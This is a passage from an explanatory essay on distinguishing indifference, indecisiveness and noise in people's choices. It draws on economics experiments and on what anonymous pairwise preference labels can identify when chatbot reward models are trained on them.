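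In a separate experiment that also let people choose several options, Bouacida likewise found widespread indifference. A complete, transitive ranking explained 96% of the observed choices once Bouacida allowed people to choose from it differently on different menus. This fits the suspicion that people include more "good enough" options when the menu is longer.

### When people may decline to choose

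People who are allowed to name several bundles still have no way to say that they can't decide. A fuller version of Gerasimou's study therefore includes 135 other subjects who could answer "I'm not choosing now". If the draw selected a menu for which they had put off choosing, they had to choose then, and received £2.10 instead of £2.40.

With this extra answer, a model can predict different behaviour for indifference and indecisiveness. In one of the models Gerasimou fitted, a person chooses only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. Offered two bundles, this person chooses both if indifferent between them and neither if unable to compare them. Reinterpreting a tie as indecision would now change the predicted choices, so the distinction no longer depends on the Eliaz–Ok rule.

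Gerasimou compared this model with ordinary utility maximization and with the model in which people choose any option that no other option beats. The limit was stricter this time, at most five misfits in 50, though naming only one of two tied bundles counted as half a misfit. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) reports that about 55% of all subjects met this limit. Utility maximization best explained the choices of 33% of all subjects, and incomplete preferences best explained those of 22%. About four in five of the subjects who met the limit had at least one tie. Of the 37 people whom the deferral model fitted best, 30 showed both ties and indecision.

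So indecisiveness seems common even for gift cards, which are much simpler than two long chatbot replies. Bouacida's results give this view less support, because allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the choices in that experiment. The two studies used different options and payments, and only Gerasimou's could use deferral to distinguish indecision from a tie.

People who could decline also made more consistent choices when they did choose. The choices of 17 of these 135 people fitted a ranking perfectly, compared with 5 of the 138 who always had to choose. Part of the difference arises because skipping a hard menu removes an opportunity for contradiction, but most of it remained after Gerasimou used simulations to adjust for this. The two groups also took part months or years apart, which weakens the comparison. *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva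 and colleagues, had already reported greater consistency among people who could defer, in two experiments with real goods.

People who had to choose also named everything on the menu more often than people who could decline (8.5% of menus against 6.9%). Some of the apparent ties among those who had to choose may therefore come from people who would have declined if they could.

### How much inconsistency indifference explains

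In the lottery experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou, allowing ties more than doubled the number of people whose choices fitted a single ranking. That result comes from the April 2025 version of the study, which RePEc's *Georgios Gerasimou* lists alongside a December 2025 revision titled *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*. Most people's choices still contradicted each other, but most of these people could still have been indifferent between some lotteries, because five choices from each menu are too few to reliably reveal every tie. A person who is indifferent between two lotteries and picks at random has a one in 16 chance of picking the same one all five times. With three tied lotteries, the chance that at least one is never picked is 38%. A tied lottery that is never picked looks inferior at that menu, which can contradict the person's choices at another.

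Merging the five rounds can also create false ties. In one pair, both lotteries offered a 30% chance of €20, but the first added a 60% chance of €10 and the second only a 50% chance. Anyone who prefers more money should prefer the first. About 8% of subjects did not always choose the better lottery in this pair or in another with an equally clear answer, and a single slip is enough for the merged choices to show a tie. Dohmen and Gerasimou point to a refinement by Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva, which counts an option as chosen only if the person picks it often enough. That would remove most slips, but the threshold would be arbitrary.

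Subjects can also form a preference during the experiment. When each round was analyzed separately with no ties allowed, 34% of subjects were fully consistent in the first round and 57.5% in the last, although they received no feedback and the menus appeared in the same order both times. Someone who tries both lotteries in the early rounds and then settles on one will look indifferent when the rounds are merged, even though they have formed a preference.

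Even choices without mistakes may fit more than one ranking. Seven lotteries can form 120 menus of two or more, of which Dohmen and Gerasimou used 15. For the people whose choices also satisfied expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, between 3 and 173 rankings fitted each person's choices. The choices therefore did not identify some ties and preferences, even for the most consistent people in the study.

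## What anonymous two-way comparisons can identify

The menu experiments followed each person through dozens of choices. AI developers often have much less data. An annotator sees two replies and has to pick one, and the developer neither records who answered nor asks the same person again. Collecting more of these answers makes the vote shares more precise, but some questions can't be answered this way. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value. For a single pair of replies, anonymous forced choices identify only one number, the share of votes for the first reply.

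Datasets that keep separate labels from several annotators for each item are rare. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares how different pools of annotators judge the same replies, needed such data and could not use two well-known datasets. PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores with no annotator identities. When a pair has a single answer, even its vote share is unknown, and a developer can only estimate it by assuming that similar pairs get similar votes.

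### Three numbers behind a vote

Saravanan and colleagues start with how annotators would respond if they weren't forced to choose. Each annotator has a stable type, which covers their values, taste and reading of the question. Shown a pair, the annotator responds "A", "B" or neither. A response of neither is called non-binary and may be a tie, a refusal, an abstention or incomparability. An annotator need not respond the same way every time. The model assumes that someone with a non-binary response flips a fair coin when forced to choose.

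Let m be an annotator's probability of responding "A" minus their probability of responding "B". It is 1 for someone who always responds "A", −1 for someone who always responds "B", and 0 for someone who leans neither way. Three quantities then describe the whole group:

- μ is the average of m over annotators, and gives the direction of the group's preference.
- τ is the variance of m over annotators, and measures persistent disagreement.
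- α is the average probability of a non-binary response.

Fair coin flips favour neither reply, so the share of annotators who choose A is (1 + μ)/2. If 70% choose A, then μ = 0.4. The table shows three groups that would each produce this result.

| | Shared lean | Firm camps | Fans and coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the annotators are | Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 40% always pick A, 60% are indifferent and flip a coin |
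| Share choosing A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two different people disagree | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| One person asked twice disagrees | 42% | 0% | 30% |
| τ | 0 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| α | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices identify μ but neither τ nor α, unless the vote is unanimous. They also work out exactly which values of τ and α remain possible for a given μ:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

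An annotator who gives a non-binary response with probability a chooses "A" or "B" with total probability 1 − a, so |m| is at most 1 − a. Averaging over annotators gives the limit on α. Because m lies between −1 and 1, m² is at most |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α. The variance τ is that average minus μ², which gives the second limit.

The proof must also show that every combination within the limits can occur. For a given α, τ is 0 if all annotators are alike. It reaches its maximum if they are all completely consistent: a share (1 − α + μ)/2 always responds "A", a share (1 − α − μ)/2 always responds "B", and the remaining α never has a preference. For μ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, this means 60% always choose A, 20% always choose B, and 20% have no preference. The last group's coin flips bring A's total to 70%. Mixing this population with one in which everyone is alike produces any τ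 in between.

The more lopsided the vote, the more tightly it limits α and τ. If 95% choose A, then μ = 0.9, so α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19. If 70% choose A, α can be anything up to 0.6. An even vote limits them least, since each can be anywhere from 0 to 1 as long as their sum is at most 1.

If two groups have the same μ, any test that uses only anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time about one of them, however much data it has. Adding other pairs doesn't help, because the model doesn't restrict how a person's answers to different pairs fit together. Ok and Tserenjigmid's menu test gets its power from such a restriction, which requires one ranking to account for every menu.

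Even μ depends on the assumption that people without a preference split evenly. Suppose reply A always appears on the left, 30 people prefer B, and 70 are indifferent and click on the left-hand reply. A then wins by 70 votes to 30, although nobody prefers it. If the tie-breaking habit is unknown, Saravanan and colleagues' limits for a 70% vote allow μ to be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7, so the vote doesn't show which reply the group prefers. Showing the replies in random order removes a bias towards the left, but not a habit of picking the longer reply when neither seems better.

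### Asking the same person twice

Repeating the question identifies τ. Two different annotators disagree when one picks A and the other picks B, which happens with probability

2 × (1 + μ)/2 × (1 − μ)/2 = (1 − μ²)/2.

By the same calculation, an annotator with direction m who is asked twice gives different answers with probability (1 − m²)/2. The average of m² over annotators is μ² + τ, so the average rate of self-disagreement is (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting this from the disagreement rate for two different people leaves τ/2.

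Persistent disagreement, τ, is therefore twice the gap between the two rates. For the firm camps, the gap is 42 percentage points and τ = 0.84. For the fans and coin-flippers, the gap is 12 points and τ = 0.24. For the group with a shared lean, both are zero.

This derivation requires that an annotator's type stays the same between the two occasions and that, given the type, the second answer is independent of the first. Changes in taste between the occasions therefore make τ too small, while annotators who remember and repeat their first answers make it too large.

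The estimate is also noisy for a single pair. If a developer asked 100 of the fans and coin-flippers twice, and already knew that μ = 0.4, the estimate of τ would still have a margin of error of about ±0.18, so a true value of 0.24 would be hard to tell from a much smaller one. The average τ over many pairs is easier to estimate. It is twice the average gap, so a developer can learn how much of a large dataset's disagreement is persistent by repeating a modest number of questions across it, even if no single pair gives a clear answer.

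### Why repeats also need a tie option

Now suppose the 60% who flip coins do have preferences but click without reading. A still gets 70% of the votes, two different people still disagree 42% of the time, and one person asked twice still gives different answers 30% of the time. Repeats give τ = 0.24 in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether random answers come from indifference or carelessness.

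A tie option can separate indifferent people from those who click at random, if people use it as intended. Indifferent people press it, so the share of people who press it is α, and those who click at random still choose A or B. But a tie option alone can't distinguish careless people from opposing camps with firm preferences, as the groups of 100 with an even split show.

| | Vote for A | One person asked twice disagrees | Answers when a tie option is available |
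|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | All report a tie |
| Everyone guesses carelessly between A and B | 50% | 50% | Half A, half B |
| Two equal, firm camps | 50% | 0% | Half A, half B |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats and a tie option together identify all three quantities, but that neither is enough alone. In their simulations, they tested rules for sorting pairs by whether they needed cleaner labels, personalization or further questions. All three kinds of pair had the same vote shares. A rule that used only anonymous forced choices did about as well as chance, and only the combination of repeats and tie reports sorted all three kinds reliably. The researchers generated these data from their own model, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how real annotators behave.

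Adding a tie option requires fewer answers than adding repeated questions. Guaranteeing that one pair is sorted correctly 95% of the time, when τ and α are at least 0.1 away from the chosen cut-offs, takes fewer than 1,000 answers with a tie option. With repeated questions, it takes about 15,000 repeated answers and 61,000 ordinary ones. These are cautious upper bounds, and far fewer answers would often be enough, but the difference is real because a tie report measures α directly, while τ has to be estimated by comparing two rates.

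With only one extra button, α still combines ties with refusals and incomparability. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "equal" and "can't compare" would identify the two shares, again provided that people press the button that applies to them. Careless clicking can also inflate α. If the 60 people who click without reading press all three buttons equally often, 20 of them will report a tie, and α will be 0.2 even though nobody in the group is indifferent.

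### Opposite tastes that cancel out

The analysis so far has treated each pair separately. Developers usually assume more structure, so that a person's answer about one pair gives information about others. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that this structure alone doesn't solve the problem. In their model, every reply has measurable features, such as relevance or style, and each person gives each feature their own weight. A reply's utility to that person is the weighted sum of its features, and people choose by the logistic rule.

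Suppose the only feature is warmth. Half the users give it a weight of w and the other half a weight of −w. If one reply is warmer than another by an amount d, the share of users who pick it is

½σ(wd) + ½σ(−wd) = ½,

because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). The vote is 50% on this pair and on every other pair. Total indifference, with w = 0 for everyone, gives the same result. So does any other value of w, and a developer with a million anonymous votes could not tell mild tastes from passionate ones.

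Letting people pick the best of three options changes this. (This is different from adding a tie option, since all three choices are now replies.) Put a blunt reply at −1 on the warmth scale, a compromise at 0 and a warm reply at 1, and let w = 2. For someone who likes warmth the utilities are −2, 0 and 2, so the chance of picking the compromise is

1 / (e^(−2) + 1 + e^2) ≈ 0.12.

The same is true of someone who likes bluntness, so the compromise gets about 12% of the votes and each extreme gets about 44%. If everyone were indifferent, each reply would get 33%.

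The compromise wins half the votes against either extreme alone, but few when both extremes are available, because nearly everyone prefers one of them to the compromise. Fluctuating tastes produced the same pattern in the menu tests.

A poor result for the compromise is informative only alongside the pairwise votes, because on its own it could mean that the compromise is a bad reply. But if everyone shared one set of utilities and chose by the logistic rule, 50–50 votes on every pair would imply equal utilities and an equal three-way split. The size of the shortfall is also informative, since the compromise would get 24% with w = 1 but only 2% with w = 4.

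The general result comes from econometrics. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved that choices of this kind identify the whole distribution of weights in a population, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to chatbot replies. One answer per person is enough if there are infinitely many people and each chooses among at least three options. The theorem also needs several other conditions:

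- Utility must be a weighted sum of known features, and choices must follow the logistic rule.
- The features must vary in every direction around a point where all the replies have the same features. The range of variation can be small.
- People's weights must be independent of the replies that they see.
- Extreme weights must be rare enough for the averages of the weights' powers not to grow too quickly, a condition that the normal distribution and most other common ones meet.

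Independence may be the hardest condition to satisfy outside an experiment. It holds if the developer assigns prompts at random, but chatbot users write their own prompts, and those who like bluntness may well ask different questions from those who like sympathy.

A narrower result needs no features. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) reports that if a population consists of two equally large types that each choose by the logistic rule, vote shares for about 6n suitable sets of two and three options are enough to recover how both types value all n options.

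None of this separates all the causes of variation. In the model, a person who guesses carelessly and a person who doesn't care about warmth both have w = 0. Three-way choices can show how many people have w = 0, but not which of them are careless and which are indifferent to warmth. They also don't show whether tastes differ between people or fluctuate within each person.

Recording which answers come from the same person is another way to tell opposite tastes from indifference. Suppose each user judges two different pairs, each with one reply that is warmer by 1. If half the users have w = 2 and half have w = −2, a user picks the warmer reply both times or the blunter reply both times about 79% of the time. If everyone is indifferent, this happens 50% of the time. So the proof that opposite tastes are undetectable depends on each person answering only once. Recovering one person's weights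 takes much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of sufficiently varied comparisons per person has to grow with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many.

The researchers tested the three-option idea on simulated users with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once which of several phrases fitted them best. The researchers then used their method, EM-DPO, to sort users into types and train a model for each. For the two opposed types, its accuracy in predicting preferences was 52% and 55% with pairs, and 58% for both with three options. Models trained with every user's true type and plenty of data reached 76% and 77%. The improvement is small, though in the predicted direction, and some of it may arise because a choice from three options carries more information than a choice from two. For the type without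 an opposite, accuracy fell slightly, from 65% to 63%.

### What the comparisons do encode

Anonymous comparisons can identify the probability that one reply beats the other, for each prompt and each pair of replies in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call this the conditional preference distribution in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Any process that produces comparisons has such a distribution, whether or not the people or machines behind it have anything like a utility.

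A Bradley–Terry model can represent this distribution only if the odds are consistent across pairs. For example, if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by four to one. In general, each reply y must have a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y)/h(y′). The score r(y) is the logarithm of h(y).

Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly if the winning and losing replies to each prompt come independently from two separate sources. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. If a developer takes all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one, a reply that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1, even though nobody has expressed a preference. The formula may fit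 badly if someone writes each winner by editing the loser, because the two replies are then no longer independent.

When the odds are not consistent, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry formula could represent the data and 6.6 points when it could not. More data reduced the error in both cases, but no amount of data would eliminate the larger error entirely.

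A bad fit is thus a warning, but fitting well does little to rule out the same problem. The population with opposite tastes splits 50–50 on every pair, which a Bradley–Terry model represents perfectly by giving all replies the same score. These scores predict every future vote share correctly, but they also make it look as if warmth doesn't matter, when everyone in the population cares about it.

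Anonymous votes can also fail to show strength of preference. Suppose 70 people prefer A by 3 points of utility and 30 prefer B by 10. A wins the vote by about 70 to 30, but the average utility favours B by 0.9 points. If both groups cared equally, the vote would be almost the same, but the average would favour A. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, and shows that DPO instead follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

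*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry and DPO identify reward differences only over the comparisons that the data cover. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the votes contain no information about whether A is better than C. A reward model will still score both, but the difference between their scores comes entirely from the model's assumptions about similar replies.

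### When all behaviour is known

Each of these results assumes something about how values lead to choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without any such assumption. Their observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, which is far more information than a set of comparisons provides. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function R, which describes what the person values, and a planner p, the decision rule that turns those values into actions. A pair (p, R) fits if applying p to R gives the behaviour.

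Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every behaviour. The proof is one line long: take a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. For a user who always picks the warm reply, three strange explanations fit as well as the obvious one:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner simply produces whatever the user does. The user is indifferent between all replies and picks warm ones out of habit.
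- The reward is 1 for whatever the user does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the most rewarding action. The user never makes a mistake.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the user does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the least rewarding action. The user dislikes warm replies and always picks what they dislike.

The first explanation is the most general form of the problem of telling indifference from preference. Total indifference, combined with a suitable decision rule, is consistent with any possible behavior.

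Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into one of the three strange pairs. So the strange pairs are never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the true planner also adds very little complexity, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

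The true explanation is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify each of a person's biases, but this is a conjecture. One bias Armstrong and Mindermann cite is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. How much the explanations differ in length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the strange explanations need only very basic operations, which any reasonable language can express briefly.

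Watching people in more situations can resolve some ambiguities if the observer knows that they act optimally, but it doesn't help here because their rationality is itself unknown. The observer needs assumptions about what counts as a plausible value or a plausible mistake, which can't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They point out that people routinely judge what others want and when others are acting irrationally, and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

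The logistic rule includes one such assumption, that people pick what they value more often than what they don't. With a fixed precision, the rule excludes both the user who always picks what they dislike and the user who is indifferent but always picks warm replies. Tie reports also need an assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees pressing a tie button as just another action. It is evidence of indifference only if people tend to press the button when they are indifferent.

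## Repeated questions, coin flips and small bonuses

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer only watches people. An experimenter can also intervene by asking the same question again, selling a coin flip, or adding a few cents to one of the options. These interventions may affect indifferent, careless and indecisive people differently even if their ordinary choices look the same. Economists have mostly tried them with small gambles for real money.

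### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries. Each lottery paid tokens worth five cents each, and the number of tokens depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In three of the ten pairs, one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every roll. One such pair offered a certain 103 tokens or a certain 98. In three other pairs, one lottery was clearly better overall, as with a certain 85 tokens against a roll for 12, 14, 16 or 96. The remaining four pairs were hard, with no obvious winner. One of these offered an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a roll for 32, 45, 45 or 56.

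Subjects first answered each question three times, with other questions in between and no warning that any would return. Later, the researchers told them about the repeats and then asked seven of the questions three times in a row. The table gives the share of subjects who switched between the lotteries at least once on each kind of pair.

| Kind of pair | Far apart, without notice | In a row, with notice |
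|---|---|---|
| One lottery at least as good on every roll | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery clearly better overall | 3% | 6% |
| No obvious winner | 90% | 70% |
| Any pair | 90% | 71% |

The figures for hard pairs are high partly because subjects had four chances to switch. On any single hard pair, 39% to 51% of subjects switched when the repeats were far apart, and 33% to 48% when they came in a row. If everyone had switched independently at these rates, about 91% would have switched on at least one hard pair when the repeats were far apart, which is close to what happened. About 88% would have done so when the repeats came in a row, but only 70% did. Switching was therefore more concentrated in some people when the repeats came in a row, and 30% of subjects never switched on a hard pair.

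Giving different answers to a repeated question is also hard to explain as error or changing taste. Tastes may shift with mood or circumstances, but probably not within seconds. Someone might misjudge the lotteries the first time, but if they know the question is the same, they can repeat their answer. If more thought had seemed worthwhile, they would have done it before answering the first time.

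Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most subjects deliberately mixed their answers to repeated questions. The researchers paid for only one randomly drawn round, so a subject who picked one lottery twice and the other once had a two-in-three chance of getting the first if that question was drawn. About 61% of subjects switched both when the repeats were far apart and when they came in a row, as expected if they were mixing deliberately. Another 23% switched only when the repeats were far apart, which fits error or changing taste. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of those who had switched in a row said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify. When the prizes were ten times larger, half of a new group still switched on a hard question.

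This interpretation assumes that the random part of a person's choice stays fixed while a question is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out a random utility model in which the random part changes with every answer. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, add that the brain may evaluate the options afresh each time, and that announcing the repeats may lead subjects to think the experimenter wants variety.

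Indifference could also explain why people vary their answers. An indifferent person has no reason to repeat an answer and may vary it out of boredom. Agranov and Ortoleva reject this explanation because exact ties should be rare, but ties were common when Gerasimou let people name several options, and in Luce's threshold theory indifference covers a range of values.

Subjects' willingness to pay for a coin flip is better evidence against indifference. When each question came up for the fourth time in the first part, subjects could pay one token to have the computer flip a coin between the lotteries. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since they can take either lottery for free, yet 29% of subjects paid at least once. Most of them did so on a hard pair, but 8% of all subjects did so on an easy one, so some probably paid by mistake or out of curiosity.

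### Paying to randomize

Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, turned this idea into what they described as a strict test for telling the two apart. If someone finds two options equally good, a coin flip between them is exactly as good as either, so paying even a cent for it is a loss. An indecisive person may find the flip worth paying for.

Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, explain why with an example of someone who has to accept or reject an unfair offer of money. Accepting is worth 5 if they consider only the money and 0 if they consider only fairness. Rejecting is worth 0 and 5. A cautious person who can't settle how to weigh the two might judge each option by its lower value, which makes accepting and rejecting both worth 0. But accepting with probability p is worth

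min{5p, 5(1 − p)},

which reaches 2.5 at p = 0.5. The mixture is better than either definite answer, so this person would pay for it.

To test this, the researchers used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the other accepts or rejects. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Each of 96 receivers first said yes or no to every offer from €0 to €10. They then chose a probability of accepting each offer, in steps of 10%. Finally, the computer drew an offer, and receivers stated whether they would pay up to €2 to replace their earlier yes or no with the probability they had chosen.

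A receiver with a complete ranking who prefers larger offers can be indifferent between accepting and rejecting at most one offer. But 86.5% of receivers chose a probability strictly between 0% and 100% for two or more offers. Of the 47 who had chosen such a probability for the unequal offer that the computer drew, 31 (66%) were willing to pay. Those who had chosen a probability between 40% and 60% would pay a median of 80 cents, compared with 10 or 20 cents for those who had chosen a probability closer to 0% or 100%. Only four of the other 49 receivers would pay anything, so careless answers to the payment question probably explain little of this willingness to pay.

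The payments are good evidence against indifference but weaker evidence for indecisiveness. Receivers were paying to replace an answer they gave earlier in the experiment. Someone who had rejected €5 by mistake, or had since changed their mind, would pay for a 60% chance of accepting it, because rejection leaves them with nothing. Noise in the first answer can therefore look like a taste for randomizing. The coin in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment avoids this problem, because subjects could still pick either lottery when they bought the coin flip.

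A person may also have a complete ranking that puts the mixture at the top, perhaps because they enjoy gambling or think that a stingy proposer deserves some risk of rejection. Refusing to pay for a coin flip doesn't prove indifference either, because, as Agranov and Ortoleva note, people who want to randomize may be able to do it themselves for free.

Reversing the prices doesn't solve this problem. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe an experiment by Shi, Qiu and others in which the coin flip was free and choosing a particular lottery cost a small fee. About 78% of subjects chose the coin flip at least once. An indifferent person would do that, but so would someone who was indecisive or whose preference was worth less than the fee.

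### Is ordinary inconsistency deliberate?

If people like to mix, their inconsistent answers to questions repeated far apart might also be deliberate. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this with 103 students in Zurich. The students saw 37 pairs of lotteries and chose from each pair four times, with other questions in between. Afterwards, they chose an urn for each pair. Every urn held four balls, each marked with one of the two lotteries, so the students could pick exactly the mixtures that four repeated answers could produce.

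Students chose an urn with both kinds of ball in 945 of 3,811 cases (25%). They had earlier divided their four answers between the lotteries in the same proportion in only 15% of those cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the two proportions are equal. Equality is a demanding standard, because someone who wants an even mixture and chooses at random each time will split their four answers two and two only 37.5% of the time. Still, if every student had randomized like this, using the proportions of their chosen urn, about 40% of cases should have matched. In more than 60% of the cases, the student had given the same answer all four times.

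Closeness to indifference predicted behaviour better. The researchers estimated each student's utilities from 20 further pairs. The closer two lotteries were in utility, the more often students contradicted themselves, and the more often they chose a mixed urn. Inconsistency and deliberate mixing can therefore occur together without one causing the other.

The same explanation fits much of the switching in Los Angeles when the repeats were far apart. Agranov and Ortoleva argued that differences in expected utility explained little once they allowed for whether a pair was hard, but "hard" and "close in value" were nearly the same thing. The lotteries' average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones. The Zurich experiment included 30 new pairs to fill that gap. Students contradicted themselves on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new ones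 and 1% of the easy ones.

People also chose to randomize less often when it cost money. In an online experiment with 221 people, participants chose a coin flip 12% of the time when it was free, but only 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence. In another with 225 people, halving every prize, which should bring the lotteries closer in value, raised the use of a free coin from 4.7% to 5.5%. This small increase supports the idea that people randomize more when options are close in value, but closeness did not clearly predict coin flips in the experiment that varied their cost.

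Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that switching answers when a question is repeated in a row shows a taste for mixing, if the opportunity to mix is obvious. They object to this explanation when the repeats are far apart, because switching then seems better explained by errors that become more common as the options get closer in value. The formula for persistent disagreement requires independent answers, so a developer using it should space out the repeats for each annotator.

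### A small bonus

Repeated questions can't identify an indifferent person who always picks the left-hand option, because their answers never vary. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. As in the small improvement argument, an indifferent person should choose whichever option carries the bonus, however small it is. Savage admitted that the tester has to know what counts as small. A ten-cent bonus would also overturn a real preference worth five cents.

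In *Revealed preference and indifferent selection* (2006), Danan credits the idea to Savage and works out what it requires. The person must be able to rank any two options and must always pick the better one. There must always be something slightly better available, such as the same option with a little more money. Preferences must be continuous, so that a tiny change to an option can't overturn a strict preference. Under these assumptions, choices reveal the whole ranking, including its ties.

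Suppose someone always picks the larger of two baskets of apples and pears, and the one with more apples if the totals are equal. When the totals are equal, adding even a tiny slice of pear to the rejected basket reverses the choice. By Danan's reasoning, this person cares only about the total and uses apples to break ties. But someone who prefers apples only when the totals are equal would make the same choices, so the test can rule out that preference only by assuming that preferences are continuous.

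The test works much less well when people make errors or can't rank the options. The table shows how a ten-cent bonus for choosing A affects people who would otherwise pick A half the time. Utility is in dollars, so β is the choice precision per dollar.

| Person | No bonus | Ten cents added to A |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, no noise | 50% | 100% |
| Indifferent, answers at random 10% of the time | 50% | 95% |
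| Indifferent, utility errors with β = 50 | 50% | 99% |
| Indifferent, utility errors with β = 1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| Indecisive | 50% | About 50% |
| Always answers at random | 50% | 50% |

A researcher would need about 3,000 answers from one person to reliably tell the 52.5% rate, which is σ(1 × 0.1), from 50%. So in practice, an indifferent person with β = 1 looks the same as someone who is indecisive or guessing. The person with β = 50 is more precise but no more indifferent.

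What the bonus measures under noise is therefore precision. If a person picks A half the time without a bonus, and a bonus of b dollars raises the rate to P, the logistic rule gives

β = ln(P / (1 − P)) / b.

A bonus also gives utility a scale, which ordinary choices can't do. It can distinguish the earlier weak preference (Δu = 0.2, β = 1) from the strong one (Δu = 2, β = 0.1), although people chose A 55% of the time in both cases. If utility is in dollars, adding $2 to A raises that rate to 90% for the weak preference but only to 60% for the strong one. This assumes that the bonus only adds to A's value and doesn't make anyone choose more carefully.

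Offering bonuses of different sizes might help identify indecisive people. With utility errors and β = 1, an indifferent person's rate of choosing the option with the bonus rises smoothly with its size, to 73% for one dollar and 88% for two. An indecisive person might stay near 50% until the bonus was large enough to decide the choice, and then always take it. But an indifferent person who ignores small sums could do the same, and averaging over people with different thresholds would smooth out the jump.

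People notice small improvements when nothing else differs. Only 4 of the 103 students in Zurich ever switched their choice between a guaranteed 98 tokens and a guaranteed 103. The bonus test is harder because people must compare the improved option with a different one, not with its earlier version.

For chatbot replies, the bonus can't be money, because an annotator offered ten cents to choose answer A might choose it just for the money. The bonus would have to be a small improvement to the reply, such as fixing a clumsy phrase in answer A. This raises Savage's difficulty again, because nobody knows in advance how much the correction is worth to the annotator.

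### Choosing an amount and stating one

Instead of trying one bonus after another, a researcher can ask people what amount would make two options equal. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, compare such valuations with ordinary choices. Let y* be the sure payment that a person values exactly as much as a certain lottery. Offered a payment of y, they take it if

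y > y* + e_c,

and when asked for their indifference point, they state

y* + e_v.

e_c and e_v are random errors that average zero. If the errors are symmetric, the person takes a payment of exactly y* half the time, and their stated values fall above and below y* equally often. With enough answers, both methods give the same indifference point.

At other payments the two methods can appear to conflict. Suppose y* is $14 and the payment on offer is $15. If errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $2 in choices and $1 in valuations, the person takes the payment 69% of the time. But 84% of the time they value the lottery at less than $15, which implies the same preference. The percentages differ only because the person's choices are noisier than their valuations. Their preferences are the same in both tasks.

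Researchers have often taken such gaps to mean that people have no stable preferences, or that one of the methods is biased. Usually, people choose the safer option more often than their valuations imply. O'Donoghue and colleagues found this pattern in 72% of 323 earlier experiments and in 80% of 424 experiments from two recent studies. When they allowed choices and valuations to have different amounts of noise, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second, even with fairly strong assumptions about symmetry.

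O'Donoghue and colleagues show that offering each person the exact amount they stated generally doesn't produce an even split of choices, because an unusually high stated value probably contains some upward error. Suppose indifference points average $10 across a population, and someone states $14. If valuation errors vary as much as indifference points, and both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of this person's indifference point is $12, so they will usually take a sure $14. If the standard deviation is $2 for both indifference points and valuation errors, and $4 for choice errors, people who state $14 will take the sure amount about 68% of the time. A researcher who expected 50% might wrongly conclude that their preferences had changed between the tasks.

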